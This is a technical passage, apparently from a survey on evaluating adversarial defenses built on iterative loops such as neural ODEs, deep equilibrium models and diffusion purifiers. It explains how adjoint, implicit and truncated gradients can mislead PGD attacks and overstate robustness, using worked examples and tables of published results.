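All four numbers are positive, so PGD would move this input the same way in each case. In an image, the error scales each direction by a different factor, so the gradient can change direction. Shortening only the backward steps doesn't fix this. With stored states, it would at best give the exact adjoint gradient along the path that the defense computed, which still isn't the derivative of the solver's steps. The calculations agree only if the defense itself solves its equation accurately.

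Zhuang and colleagues avoid both faults by applying checkpointing to the solver. They store the state and length of every step that the solver accepts, then rerun and differentiate the steps one at a time. On image classification, networks that they trained with these gradients made half as many errors as networks trained with the adjoint method.

### Solvers that choose their own steps

An adaptive solver tries a step, estimates its error, and shortens the step if the error exceeds a tolerance. The image therefore affects the output through both the state and the step lengths. Zhuang and colleagues treat the accepted lengths as constants, because differentiating through the search for them makes the graph much deeper and might make gradients vanish or explode. This hardly matters for an accurate solver, whose output barely depends on the step lengths. With a loose tolerance, treating the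 lengths as constants leaves out part of the gradient.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind CNN-F, came across the effect of adaptive solvers while testing their own defense in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They designed a neural ODE block that is provably stable, meaning that a small enough change to its input causes only a small change to its output, however long the equation runs. They replaced the first layer of a small residual network with one such block and trained the network on CIFAR-10 without attacked images. It reached 91.57% clean accuracy and kept 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. A similar network with adversarial training reached 76.29% clean accuracy and 45.24% under attack.

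The theorem gives little reason to expect so much robustness, because it guarantees only that small enough perturbations are safe, not that 0.031 is small enough. In the simplified linear version of the block, a perturbation keeps its length throughout.

The team then tested different solvers on a larger network. Robust accuracy was 0% with each of two fixed-step solvers and between 58% and 71% with three adaptive ones. An ordinary neural ODE without the stability property showed the same pattern, with 0% robust accuracy for fixed steps and 42.69% for an adaptive solver. Accuracy with the adaptive solver fell to 13.14% when PGD ran for 1,000 steps.

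Two other attacks showed that the stabilized network was not robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between the classifier's scores, reduced its accuracy from 62.35% to 0%. SPSA, which estimates a gradient from values of the loss, reduced it to 11.68%. The adversarially trained network kept 39.77% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 65.97% under SPSA.

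Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive step lengths disturb the gradient enough to mislead PGD. The robustness was clearly false, but this explanation is less certain. They trained a separate network for each solver, so the networks differed as well as the solvers. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 made the step lengths vary about ten times less during an attack, yet robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 71.20% to 63.87%. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients through the same adaptive solver, and it succeeded completely. A saturated cross-entropy loss, as in the ballot classifiers, would explain that result at least as well. The team did not compare adjoint gradients with direct backpropagation, so the experiment does not measure errors from reversal.

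### SODEF

SODEF provides that comparison. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021; not the Kang of DiffAttack) placed a neural ODE layer between an image classifier's feature extractor and its final layer. They wanted every image's features to lie near a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium, a point where the state stops moving and to which it returns after a small push. A small perturbation of the features would then die away before the final layer.

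An equilibrium is stable in this sense if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $f$ there have negative real parts. Finding the eigenvalues of large matrices during training takes a lot of computation, so Kang and colleagues used a simpler condition that guarantees stability. Every diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They added penalties to the training loss that favour such matrices and keep $f$ close to zero at the features. They also fixed the weights of the final layer so that the directions for different classes lie as far apart as possible.

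The theory covers perturbations within some unspecified distance of an equilibrium. Beyond that distance, the layer could pull the features towards the equilibrium of a wrong class, as the double well does with a state that has crossed the ridge. The layer also acts only after the feature extractor, which may already have magnified the attack.

SODEF is close to the worst case for the adjoint method, because its designers trained the layer to contract. Croce and colleagues give the integration time as $T = 5$, so if an eigenvalue stayed at −3 along the whole path, integrating backwards would multiply errors by $e^{15}$, or about 3 million.

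SODEF's designers reported 57.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 when they added it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. They ran AutoAttack on SODEF itself and also tested it on images built to fool the classifier alone. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) lists the 57.76% as the result with adjoint gradients. When Lee and Kim instead backpropagated directly through the solver, again under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 49.28%, below that of the classifier alone.

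Croce and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using any gradient through the ODE layer. They found that most of the images in the original transfer test were clean, because AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails and the classifier alone resists more than half of the attacks. They instead ran a variant of PGD on the classifier alone, kept increasing the loss even after the classifier made a mistake, and passed the resulting images to SODEF. SODEF's accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone under AutoAttack. That gap is too small to show that SODEF does harm, but the defense's reported gain of four points did not hold up.

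Lee and Kim's comparison is the cleanest evidence here against adjoint gradients, because it changes the gradient but keeps the same defense and type of attack. The adjoint figure appears to come from the original evaluation, though, so other details of the two runs may differ.

### DiffPure's constant-memory gradient

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) chose the adjoint method so they could attack their purifier, DiffPure, with AutoAttack and the full gradient, as others did with ordinary classifiers. This was meant to be stricter than earlier tests of purifiers, which had avoided the full gradient.

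Their purifier lends itself to this. It first adds noise to the image in a single calculation,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$, which falls as the diffusion time $t^*$ grows, sets how much of the image remains. Backpropagation through this only multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The purifier then removes the noise by solving a stochastic equation from $t^*$ down to 0. Since the strength of the noise in that equation doesn't depend on the state, the simple form of the stochastic adjoint equation applies. Nie and colleagues start from the purified image, solve for the state and the gradient together from 0 back up to $t^*$, and replay the random walk in reverse. Memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps.

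They stated that the gradient closely matches its true value if the solver's numerical error is small. That condition is hard to meet with a denoiser, which has to bring many different noisy images close to the same clean one. It therefore contracts in the directions it treats as noise, and the reversal has to pull those images apart again.

With these gradients, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet. Lee and Kim challenged this in 2023. Under a PGD attack with gradients averaged over random draws, DiffPure had 74.38% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients through a shorter version of the purifier. This doesn't isolate the adjoint method's effect, because the shorter version is a different function and has less randomness. The checkpointed attack in *ADBM*, which left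 45.83% robust accuracy, is better evidence because its gradient went through all the steps of the defense. *ADBM* attacked a slightly different version of DiffPure, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 points.

Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating directly through the whole defense when memory allows, and otherwise through a shorter process rather than using the adjoint method. Checkpointing removes most of the need to shorten the process. The adjoint method saved only about 1% of the memory that checkpointing would have used, because both methods have to build the graph of each denoising step, and that graph takes far more memory than the stored states of a CIFAR-10 image.

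## Implicit gradients at a fixed point

The adjoint method's errors come from rebuilding the path that led to the final state. If the loop has settled to a fixed point, an attacker doesn't need the path. The final state then solves an equation, and the attacker can compute the gradient by differentiating that equation at the final state.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, built networks around this idea. They had noticed that networks that repeat one layer tend to settle down as the number of repetitions grows, so they looked for the limit directly. The equilibrium networks of the earlier sections descend from their deep equilibrium model, whose layer $F$ and final state $z^*$ satisfy

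$$z^* = F(z^*, x).$$

The solver starts from a state of zeros and searches for a point where $F(z,x) - z$ is zero. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, a general equation solver that usually finds such a point faster than applying the layer repeatedly. In their language experiments, their models used up to 88% less memory in training than comparable networks. Later versions classify images.

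### Differentiating the equation

Suppose the image changes by a tiny amount $dx$ and the fixed point moves by $dz$ in response. Let $A$ and $B$ be the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the image, both taken at the fixed point. The two sides of the equation must stay equal, so

$$dz = A\,dz + B\,dx, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I-A)^{-1}B.$$

The implicit function theorem says when this calculation is legitimate. If $F$ is continuously differentiable and the matrix $I - A$ has an inverse, then the equation defines $z^*$ as a differentiable function of the image in some neighbourhood of $x$, and its derivative is the one above. *DEFlow* (2026), which uses equilibrium layers for reinforcement learning, states the same two conditions. With $g$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the final state, the attacker's gradient is

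$$\nabla_x L = B^\top (I - A^\top)^{-1} g.$$

In the scalar loop $z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + x$, $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 1, so the derivative of the fixed point with respect to $x$ is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Unrolling the loop gives a sum that converges to the same value. The formula does not depend on the starting state, the number of steps or the solver, so an attacker does not have to differentiate through a solver such as Broyden's method.

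### The backward pass is another fixed-point problem

Nobody inverts $I - A$ directly. The matrix can have more than a million rows and a million columns, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, point out. The attacker instead looks for the vector $u$ that satisfies

$$u = A^\top u + g,$$

and then computes $B^\top u$. This is a fixed-point equation like the one in the forward pass, but it is linear, because $A$ and $g$ stay the same throughout. Each evaluation of the right-hand side takes one backward pass through a single copy of the layer. The attacker needs memory for that one layer's graph, however many iterations the solver takes. According to Geng and colleagues, earlier equilibrium networks used more than 30 Broyden iterations on this equation for every gradient.

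Simple repetition from $u = 0$ produces $g$, then $g + A^\top g$, then $g + A^\top g + (A^\top)^2 g$. These are the partial sums of the Neumann series,

$$(I - A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

with $A$ transposed. Unrolling an input-injected loop gives a similar sum, except that its Jacobians come from the different states the loop passed through. The two agree for an unrolled loop that starts at the fixed point and runs forever.

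The series converges only if all eigenvalues of $A$ have absolute values below 1, whereas the formula only requires that none of them equals 1. Suppose $A$ is the single number −1.5. The exact factor $1/(1-A)$ is 0.4, but the partial sums of the series are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and so on, with growing swings. This can happen in an equilibrium network because Broyden's method can find a fixed point that simple iteration would move away from. Replacing $F(z,x)$ with the average of $F(z,x)$ and $z$ leaves the fixed points where they are but changes $A$ from −1.5 to −0.25. The damped series, including the factor of 1/2 from the averaging, then converges to 0.4.

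### Stopping the series early

Ten terms of the series give 6.5 in the scalar example, against the exact 10. PGD would not notice, because the sign is right. With more than one dimension, stopping early can also change the direction. Take a state of two numbers and a single pixel $p$:

$$z_1 \leftarrow 0.9\,z_1 + p, \qquad z_2 \leftarrow 0.5\,z_2 - 3p.$$

The fixed point is $(10p, -6p)$, so the loss $z_1 + z_2$ has derivative 4 with respect to the pixel $p$. The slow direction takes many terms to reach its full size, while the fast one is nearly complete after five.

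| Terms of the series | Contribution through $z_1$ | Contribution through $z_2$ | Gradient at the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 4.10 | −5.81 | −1.72 |
| 10 | 6.51 | −5.99 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 9.95 | −6.00 | 3.95 |
| Exact | 10.00 | −6.00 | 4.00 |

With eight terms or fewer, PGD moves this pixel the wrong way.

Researchers who train equilibrium networks often stop the series early on purpose. Fung and colleagues' Jacobian-free backpropagation keeps only the first term, and *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) describes it as a gradient through a single unrolled iteration. Geng and colleagues' phantom gradient keeps $k$ terms, with damping. One version sums the damped series at the fixed point, and the other unrolls $k$ damped steps starting from it. More terms make the gradient more accurate, while stronger damping makes the calculation more numerically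 stable but slows its convergence. On ImageNet, the phantom gradient made the backward pass 12 times faster and produced slightly better networks than the exact gradient did.

Geng and colleagues also prove that if the approximation is close enough, the phantom gradient has a positive inner product with the exact gradient, so a small step along it raises the loss. However, the required closeness depends on the layer's least sensitive direction, so the condition becomes very strict if the layer barely responds to some change in its input. The guarantee also doesn't cover sign-based PGD, which uses only the signs of the phantom gradient. Suppose the exact gradient at three pixels is (1, −0.9, −0.9) and the phantom gradient is (10, 0.1, 0.1). Their inner product is 9.82, but PGD takes a small step along (1, 1, 1), which lowers the loss because $1 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.8$.

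Training can tolerate this error, and Geng and colleagues suggest that some gradient noise may even help. In a robustness test, however, a poor gradient weakens the attack, so the network looks more robust than it is. An attacker who uses an approximate gradient should therefore raise $k$ until the robust accuracy stops falling.

### Where the formula stops applying

The formula assumes that a fixed point exists, that the solver reached it, that $I - A$ is invertible, and that the defense outputs that fixed point. Each assumption can fail, and the attacker's software will usually return a result anyway.

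A loop may have no fixed point. One example is $z_{t+1} = z_t^2 + x$, starting from 0. For $x = 0.24$ the state settles at 0.4, where the implicit derivative is 5. An attacker with the usual budget of 0.031 can raise $x$ to 0.271, and would predict from this derivative that the state rises to about 0.56. But there is no fixed point for any $x$ above 0.25, and at $x = 0.271$ the state passes 0.5 and reaches 3 by the twentieth step. A defense that stops after eight steps would return 0.516. The implicit formula gives about −31 at that state, which isn't the derivative of anything the defense computes and has the wrong sign, since raising $x$ raises the output.

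In the same loop, $I - A$ is not invertible at $x = 0.25$, where the fixed point is 0.5 and $A$ is exactly 1, so the formula divides by zero. At $x = 0.2499$ the derivative is 50. That value is correct, but it is accurate only for tiny changes in $x$. The backward iteration also closes only 2% of the remaining gap at each step, so an attacker who stops after ten iterations gets about 9 instead of 50.

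Even when a fixed point exists, the solver may stop before reaching it. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the two usual stopping rules, a maximum number of steps and a tolerance on the change in state between steps. A small change does not mean the state is close to the fixed point. In the loop with factor 0.9, the remaining distance is nine times the last change, and with a factor of 0.999 it would be 999 times.

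Yang and colleagues measured how this affects attacks. They used the implicit gradient to adversarially train an equilibrium network on CIFAR-10, with only eight forward and seven backward solver steps. The solver did not converge, and $\|F(z,x) - z\|$ was more than 75% of $\|F(z,x)\|$ at every step. They then ran several attacks at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack on the unconverged network | Accuracy |
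|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, phantom gradient | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, phantom gradient | 36.39% |
| Square, which uses no gradient | 5.95% |

Images attacked with the implicit gradient were slightly easier for the network than the clean ones. The phantom gradient did better, probably because it backpropagates through real applications of the layer and doesn't depend on the state having settled, but it still missed most of the adversarial images that Square found. Training may have made the problem worse, because it used the same faulty implicit gradient to generate its attacked images. The network could have learned to make that gradient misleading instead of learning to resist attacks. A second network, which Yang and colleagues trained with phantom gradients and the same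 few steps, came much closer to satisfying the fixed-point equation, with a relative difference of 0.04.

Computing this relative difference takes one extra evaluation of the layer, and an attacker should compute it for every attacked image, not only for clean ones. The corresponding check for the backward equation is the difference between $A^\top u + g$ and $u$. If either is large, the attacker should not trust the gradient. The gradient can still be wrong when both are small, because the layer may contract very slowly or have no fixed point nearby. In the loop $z_{t+1} = z_t^2 + x$ with $x = 0.271$, the relative difference at the state 0.516 is only 0.04, yet no fixed point exists and the implicit gradient has the wrong sign. A finite-difference test of the whole defense would expose this error.

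The defense may also output something other than the fixed point. CNN-F ran for only two iterations in the 2020 experiments and averaged its outputs over them. A loop may also have a fixed point but never approach it. Starting from 0, the loop $z_{t+1} = -z_t + x$ alternates between 0 and $x$, but its fixed point is $x/2$. The implicit derivative is 0.5, but the derivative of the output is 0 after an even number of steps and 1 after an odd number.

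Some loops have several fixed points, and the formula then describes only the one the solver found. A small change to the image could send the solver to a different fixed point, as happens at the ridge of the double well, and the implicit gradient does not reflect this. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) mentions a design by Winston and Kolter that always has a single fixed point, but ordinary equilibrium networks do not guarantee this.

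### Nearly converged is not always close enough

If a loop runs for a fixed number of steps and gets close to its fixed point, the implicit gradient might seem a safe substitute for unrolling. The state and its derivative can converge at different times, however. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, restate an older result by Gilbert for a step that contracts by a factor $\kappa$. After $t$ steps, the error in the state is of order $\kappa^t$, while the error in the unrolled derivative is of order $t\kappa^t$. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, give an explicit bound,

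$$\dot e_t \le \kappa^t\,\dot e_0 + t\,\kappa^{t-1}\,\Gamma\, e_0,$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error in the state, $\dot e_t$ the error in the derivative after $t$ steps, and $\Gamma$ a constant that is larger when the Jacobians change quickly from state to state. The second term can rise for many steps before it falls.

*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) studied this rise for loops that minimise a quadratic function by gradient descent. With the step size that converges fastest, the error in the derivative can grow for about as many steps as the problem's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. Smaller steps shorten or remove the rise but slow the final convergence.

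All of these papers treat the fixed point's derivative as the truth and the unrolled derivative as the estimate. For an attacker the roles are reversed whenever the defense stops after a set number of steps, because the classifier then sees the output of those steps and not the fixed point. Take the loop

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - 0.1\,(x\,z_t - 1), \qquad z_0 = -9,$$

with $x = 1$. It contracts by a factor of 0.9 and its fixed point is $1/x$, which has a derivative of −1.

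| Steps | State | True derivative of the output | Implicit formula at that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.49 | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.58 |
| 50 | 0.95 | −0.71 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | −0.997 | −0.9997 |

After 30 steps the state has covered 96% of the distance to the fixed point, yet the implicit formula gives a derivative with the wrong sign. By 100 steps it hardly matters which derivative the attacker uses. The example depends on a bad starting state. If the loop starts from 0, as equilibrium networks usually do, the true derivative after 30 steps is −0.82 and the implicit formula gives −0.96.

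Ablin and colleagues also found that if the loop minimises the loss itself, some errors cancel and the gradient improves about twice as fast as the state. Attackers can't count on this, because they use the classifier's loss and the loop minimises a different function. Without the cancellation, the error in the implicit gradient shrinks only in proportion to the error in the state.

### Loops that forget the image

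If a loop uses the image only as its starting state, the image does not appear in the step, so $B$ and the implicit gradient are both zero. This is correct if the step is contractive. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that repeating a contractive step leads to the same fixed point from any starting state. The image therefore has no effect on the output.

If the loop has several fixed points, a gradient of zero is much less informative. In the double-well loop, the implicit gradient is zero at an input of 0.02, although the usual budget is enough to flip the answer there. Unrolling the loop gives a derivative that is tiny but has the right sign.

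Purifiers bring a further complication, because a good one should leave clean images alone. Every clean image is then a fixed point, and these points form a continuous set. Let one step be

$$(z_1, z_2) \leftarrow (z_1,\ 0.5\,z_2),$$

so that the first number carries the content of the image and the second the disturbance. The loop turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0)$, and the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is 1. But $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1 in that direction, so $I - A$ has no inverse. The implicit equation becomes $0 \cdot dz_1 = 0$, which any value of $dz_1$ satisfies. Which clean image the loop reaches depends on the path, and the fixed-point equation does not contain the path.

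Implicit gradients therefore suit loops that use the input at every step and converge to a fixed point. Guided diffusion purifiers also use the input at every step, but they run for a set number of steps, add fresh noise at each one, and never reach a fixed point.

### Solving the attack and the network together

A PGD attack on an equilibrium network solves two fixed-point problems at every step, one forwards and one backwards. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, avoid this by updating the state, the backward vector and the image at the same time:

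$$z \leftarrow (1-\alpha_z)\,z + \alpha_z F(z,x),$$
$$u \leftarrow (1-\alpha_u)\,u + \alpha_u\,(A^\top u + g),$$
$$x \leftarrow \Pi\left(x + \alpha_x B^\top u\right).$$

$A$, $B$ and $g$ come from the current state and image, the $\alpha$s are step sizes, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the attack budget. If $z$, $u$ and $x$ converge together, $z$ is the network's true fixed point for the final image, $u$ solves the backward equation, and $x$ is a point where the gradient gives no direction that improves the attack within the budget. A standard acceleration method for fixed-point problems speeds up the whole system.

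On a network for handwritten digits, 80 joint steps took 1.4 seconds per image and 20 PGD steps took 4.4 seconds, so one PGD step took about as long as 12 joint steps. Gurumurthy and colleagues also compared the strength of the two attacks, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. Against a digit network without adversarial training, the joint attack left 65.9% accuracy and PGD left 80.1%. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network had almost no accuracy left under either attack. On the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under the two attacks was within about a point, and each attack did slightly worse against a network trained to resist it, which is a good reason to run both. The comparison included no gradient-free attack, so both may have missed the same weaknesses.

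The joint system is harder to solve than the network alone. It often took 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary equilibrium network, and Gurumurthy and colleagues warn that stopping early in adversarial training would seriously reduce robustness. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the coupling between the three updates, since every change to the image moves the fixed points that the other two are approaching. If the solver stops early, $z$ is not the state the network would compute for the final image, and the loss the attack has tracked may be wrong. The attacker therefore has to run the final image through the real network to check whether the attack succeeded.

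## Truncated unrolls and attacks on intermediate states

The implicit gradient depends only on the state where a loop ends, while full unrolling uses every state along the way. Many attacks fall in between, and three of the methods they use are easy to confuse:

- **Cutting the backward pass.** The attacker runs all $T$ steps forwards but backpropagates through only the last $K$, treating the state before them as a constant. This is truncated backpropagation.
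- **Stopping the forward loop early.** The attacker runs fewer than $T$ steps and differentiates all of them. The gradient is exact, but it belongs to a shorter loop.
- **Attacking several intermediate states.** The attacker computes a loss or a gradient at several points along the loop and combines the results.

Two 30-step loops show the difference. The first is the input-injected loop from the previous section, $z_{t+1} = z_t - 0.1\,(x\,z_t - 1)$, with $z_0 = -9$ and $x = 1$. The second is $z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t$ with $z_0 = x$, so the input only sets the starting state.

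| Calculation | Derivative, input-injected loop | Derivative, loop that starts from the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 steps | 0.46 | 0.042 |
| Backward pass cut after the last 10 steps | −0.18 | 0 |
| Forward loop stopped after 10 steps | 3.22 | 0.35 |
| Average over the states after 10, 20 and 30 steps | 1.83 | 0.17 |

### Cutting the backward pass

In an input-injected loop, backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps keeps the gradient contributions from the last $K$ times the image enters the loop and drops the earlier ones. If every step contracts by a factor $L$, the bound on the dropped part is $L^K$ times the bound on the whole gradient. With $L = 0.9$, that is 35% for ten steps and 0.5% for fifty. With $L = 0.999$, keeping only ten steps can drop 99% of the gradient. The dropped part can also determine the sign. In the example, the attacker has to backpropagate through at least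 19 of the 30 steps to get a positive derivative.

The bias is much worse when the loop expands differences. If each step multiplies them by 1.1, the last ten of 100 steps contribute about 16 to a derivative of about 138,000.

If a loop uses the image only to set its first state, the gradient with respect to the image is zero unless the attacker backpropagates through every step. Software may raise an error when the backward pass is truncated, but some code silently fills in zeros. PGD then never moves the image, and the evaluator records the clean accuracy as robust accuracy. An attacker can avoid this by passing the gradient at the cut straight to the image, treating the skipped steps as the identity function, which is a form of BPDA.

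A biased gradient can still be good enough to break a defense. Croce and colleagues showed this with a defense from 2021 that adds a correction to each layer's output in a classifier. The defense chooses the corrections with a few steps of gradient descent, then runs the image through the corrected network once more. Its designers argued that the gradient of this procedure was too difficult to compute. Since the image enters the last pass directly, Croce and colleagues differentiated only that pass and treated the corrections as constants.

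The original defended network was not public, so they trained their own copy. At a budget of 2/255, images built to fool the undefended classifier reduced the copy's accuracy to 34.5%. The same 20-step PGD attack with the truncated gradient reduced its accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger variant of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

Truncation can even help when the full gradient is unreliable. Shor and colleagues' truncated attacks beat their attack through the full loop. The loop was input-injected, so the shorter backward pass still reached the image. But such a result suggests that something is wrong with the full gradient, and an evaluator should find out what before relying on either gradient.

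### Early states that only looked robust

An equilibrium network can easily stop early. Every state its solver passes through has the same shape as the final one, so the same output layer can classify from any of them. Yang and colleagues used this to test how robust each state was.

They trained equilibrium networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, then ran ten steps of PGD with the standard gradient, computed at the final state. In every configuration they tried, some intermediate state was more robust than the final one. In the smaller of their two network sizes, trained with phantom gradients, the third state was the most robust. This suggested a simple defense of always stopping at the point that works best on a separate set of images.

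But the attack had never targeted those states. Neither the implicit gradient nor the phantom gradient at the final state passes through the solver's earlier states, so the attacker learns only how to change the final state. Yang and colleagues call this a gray-box attack because it ignores part of what a white-box attacker knows.

For example, the input-injected loop in the table has a derivative of about −1 after 100 steps, so an attacker who wants to raise the output lowers $x$. After ten steps the derivative is 3.22, so lowering $x$ by 0.031 lowers that state by about 0.1. A classifier that uses the state after ten steps would look extremely robust against this attack, even though raising $x$ would affect that state more than the final state.

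### Aiming a gradient at each state

Yang and colleagues built two gradient estimates for the intermediate states. The simultaneous adjoint solves the backward equation alongside the forward one. At each state $z_n$, let $A_n$ and $B_n$ be the layer's derivatives with respect to the state and the image, and $g_n$ the gradient of the loss if the classifier read that state. Starting from $u_0 = 0$, the attack computes

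$$v_n = A_n^\top u_n + g_n - u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta\,M_n v_n.$$

Here $v_n$ measures how far $u_n$ is from solving the backward equation at the current state, and $\beta$ is a step size. $M_n$ is the estimate of the inverse of $A_n^\top - I$ that Broyden's method already maintains for the forward pass. The gradient for the image at step $n$ is then $B_n^\top u_n$.

This resembles the joint attack of Gurumurthy and colleagues, but it keeps the image fixed while $z$ and $u$ change, which makes the system easier to solve. Yang and colleagues prove that $u_n$ converges under certain assumptions, but the attack does not depend on convergence. They chose $\beta$ to make the attack as strong as possible.

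The other estimate, unrolled intermediates, is truncated backpropagation from an intermediate state. The attacker takes $z_n$ as a constant, applies the layer $k$ more times with damping,

$$\hat z_{j+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_j + \lambda F(\hat z_j, x), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_n,$$

and backpropagates through those $k$ applications. With $z_n$ at the fixed point, this is the phantom gradient.

Either estimate gives one gradient per state. The attacker can use one of these gradients or average them all, which Yang and colleagues call a gradient ensemble. They tested these attacks on three versions of each network: one that classifies from the final state, one that stops early, and one that averages all states before classifying.

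The next table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The short network took 8 forward solver steps and trained with phantom gradients, and the long one took 50 forward and 50 backward steps and trained with implicit gradients. "Adjoint" means the simultaneous adjoint, and "unrolled" means unrolled intermediates. The word after either label shows where the attack took its gradient.

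| Network and state it reads | Clean | Adjoint, final | Adjoint, intermediate | Adjoint, averaged | Unrolled, final | Unrolled, intermediate | Unrolled, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, final | 78.03% | 49.81% | 59.49% | 54.91% | 42.67% | 62.24% | 51.52% |
| Short, early | 79.57% | 54.90% | 39.19% | 42.76% | 51.90% | 29.38% | 34.20% |
| Short, average | 79.67% | 51.52% | 52.43% | 49.47% | 49.02% | 55.10% | 47.12% |
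| Long, final | 73.51% | 37.77% | 70.52% | 43.70% | 36.70% | 69.29% | 48.08% |
| Long, early | 86.98% | 75.25% | 12.44% | 40.12% | 73.93% | 18.24% | 26.22% |
| Long, average | 75.12% | 40.20% | 72.41% | 45.06% | 39.18% | 68.83% | 49.10% |

Under the unrolled attack on the final state, stopping early seemed to raise robust accuracy by 9 points for the short network and 37 for the long one. Under the strongest attack on each version, stopping early lowered it by 13 and 24 points, respectively. The long network's early state had the highest clean accuracy in the table and the lowest robust accuracy. Adversarial training had probably done little to make that state robust, because the training attacks also targeted only the final one.

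An attack on an intermediate state can also be weak against the final state. The intermediate attack that cut the accuracy of the short network's early readout to 29.38% left its final readout at 62.24%, about 20 points higher than under the final-state attack. Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate gradient that most reduced the early readout's accuracy, then used the same choice against the final and averaged readouts. The intermediate columns are therefore weak evidence about those two readouts.

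Averaging the states was most robust, at 47.12% for the short network and 39.18% for the long one, 4 and 2 points higher than using the final state. The most effective attack used the averaged gradient against the short network and the gradient at the final state against the long one. With 50 solver steps, many of the averaged states are probably close to the final one, so the gradient at the final state is nearly the right one to use.

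### How much of the gain survives

Both gradients are estimates, and Yang and colleagues found that they depended on details of the computation. The best unrolled attack on the short network's third state started from the first state and took a single undamped step. Starting from the third state itself gave a weak attack, and unrolling too many steps also weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation has to spread through later solver steps before it does much harm.

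The simultaneous adjoint was also clearly weaker than standard PGD against a network without adversarial training. It left 8.90% accuracy when the attacker took the gradient at the final state, while standard PGD left 0%.

An attacker could compute the exact gradient here instead of estimating it. A network that stops at the third state runs three solver steps, and one that averages eight states runs eight. Both loops are short enough to unroll exactly, including the solver's updates to its estimate of the inverse Jacobian. Using the exact gradient might lower the accuracies further.

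Another warning sign is that AutoAttack, which should be stronger, sometimes did worse than ten steps of PGD. Yang and colleagues' larger network, which has 48 million parameters, kept 54.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and 51.70% under PGD when it averaged its states. They attribute this to AutoAttack fitting the supplied gradient too closely, so that its images transfer poorly to a readout that uses other states.

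This affects their conclusion that equilibrium networks are about as robust as ordinary ones. They compare the equilibrium network's 54.09% under AutoAttack with 52.19% for an ordinary network of the same size. But PGD had already found adversarial images that brought the equilibrium network down to 51.70%, so its robust accuracy is at most 51.70%. For the smaller pair, the lowest figures are 47.12% for the equilibrium network and 48.51% for the ordinary one. The two kinds of network seem close in robustness, but these results don't show an advantage for equilibrium networks. Counting an image as robust only when every attack fails on it would probably lower the equilibrium networks' figures further.

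### Averaging gradients along a purifier's path

A purifier that works directly on the image produces a series of intermediate images, and an ordinary classifier can take any of them as input. Croce and colleagues used this to break a purifier that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2020.

The purifier relies on self-supervision, meaning that it uses a training signal that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of the image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, and changes the image to reduce the difference between the classifier's outputs on them:

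$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2.$$

It takes five PGD steps on this loss, repeats this for eleven limits on how much the image may change, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Purifying one image takes 110 forward and backward passes. In tests by Croce and colleagues, classification was 518 times slower than with the classifier alone.

Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on images built with the single-step fast gradient sign method on the undefended classifier. In their evaluation this attack was often stronger than PGD, which usually means the PGD attack wasn't working properly.

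Unrolling this loop would not have helped much. If each purification step uses only the signs of its gradient, as PGD usually does, the purified image is the input plus a shift that stays constant under tiny changes to the input. Backpropagating through the loop then returns the gradient at the purified image unchanged. That gradient doesn't reflect how a slightly larger change to the input could flip some signs and alter the shift.

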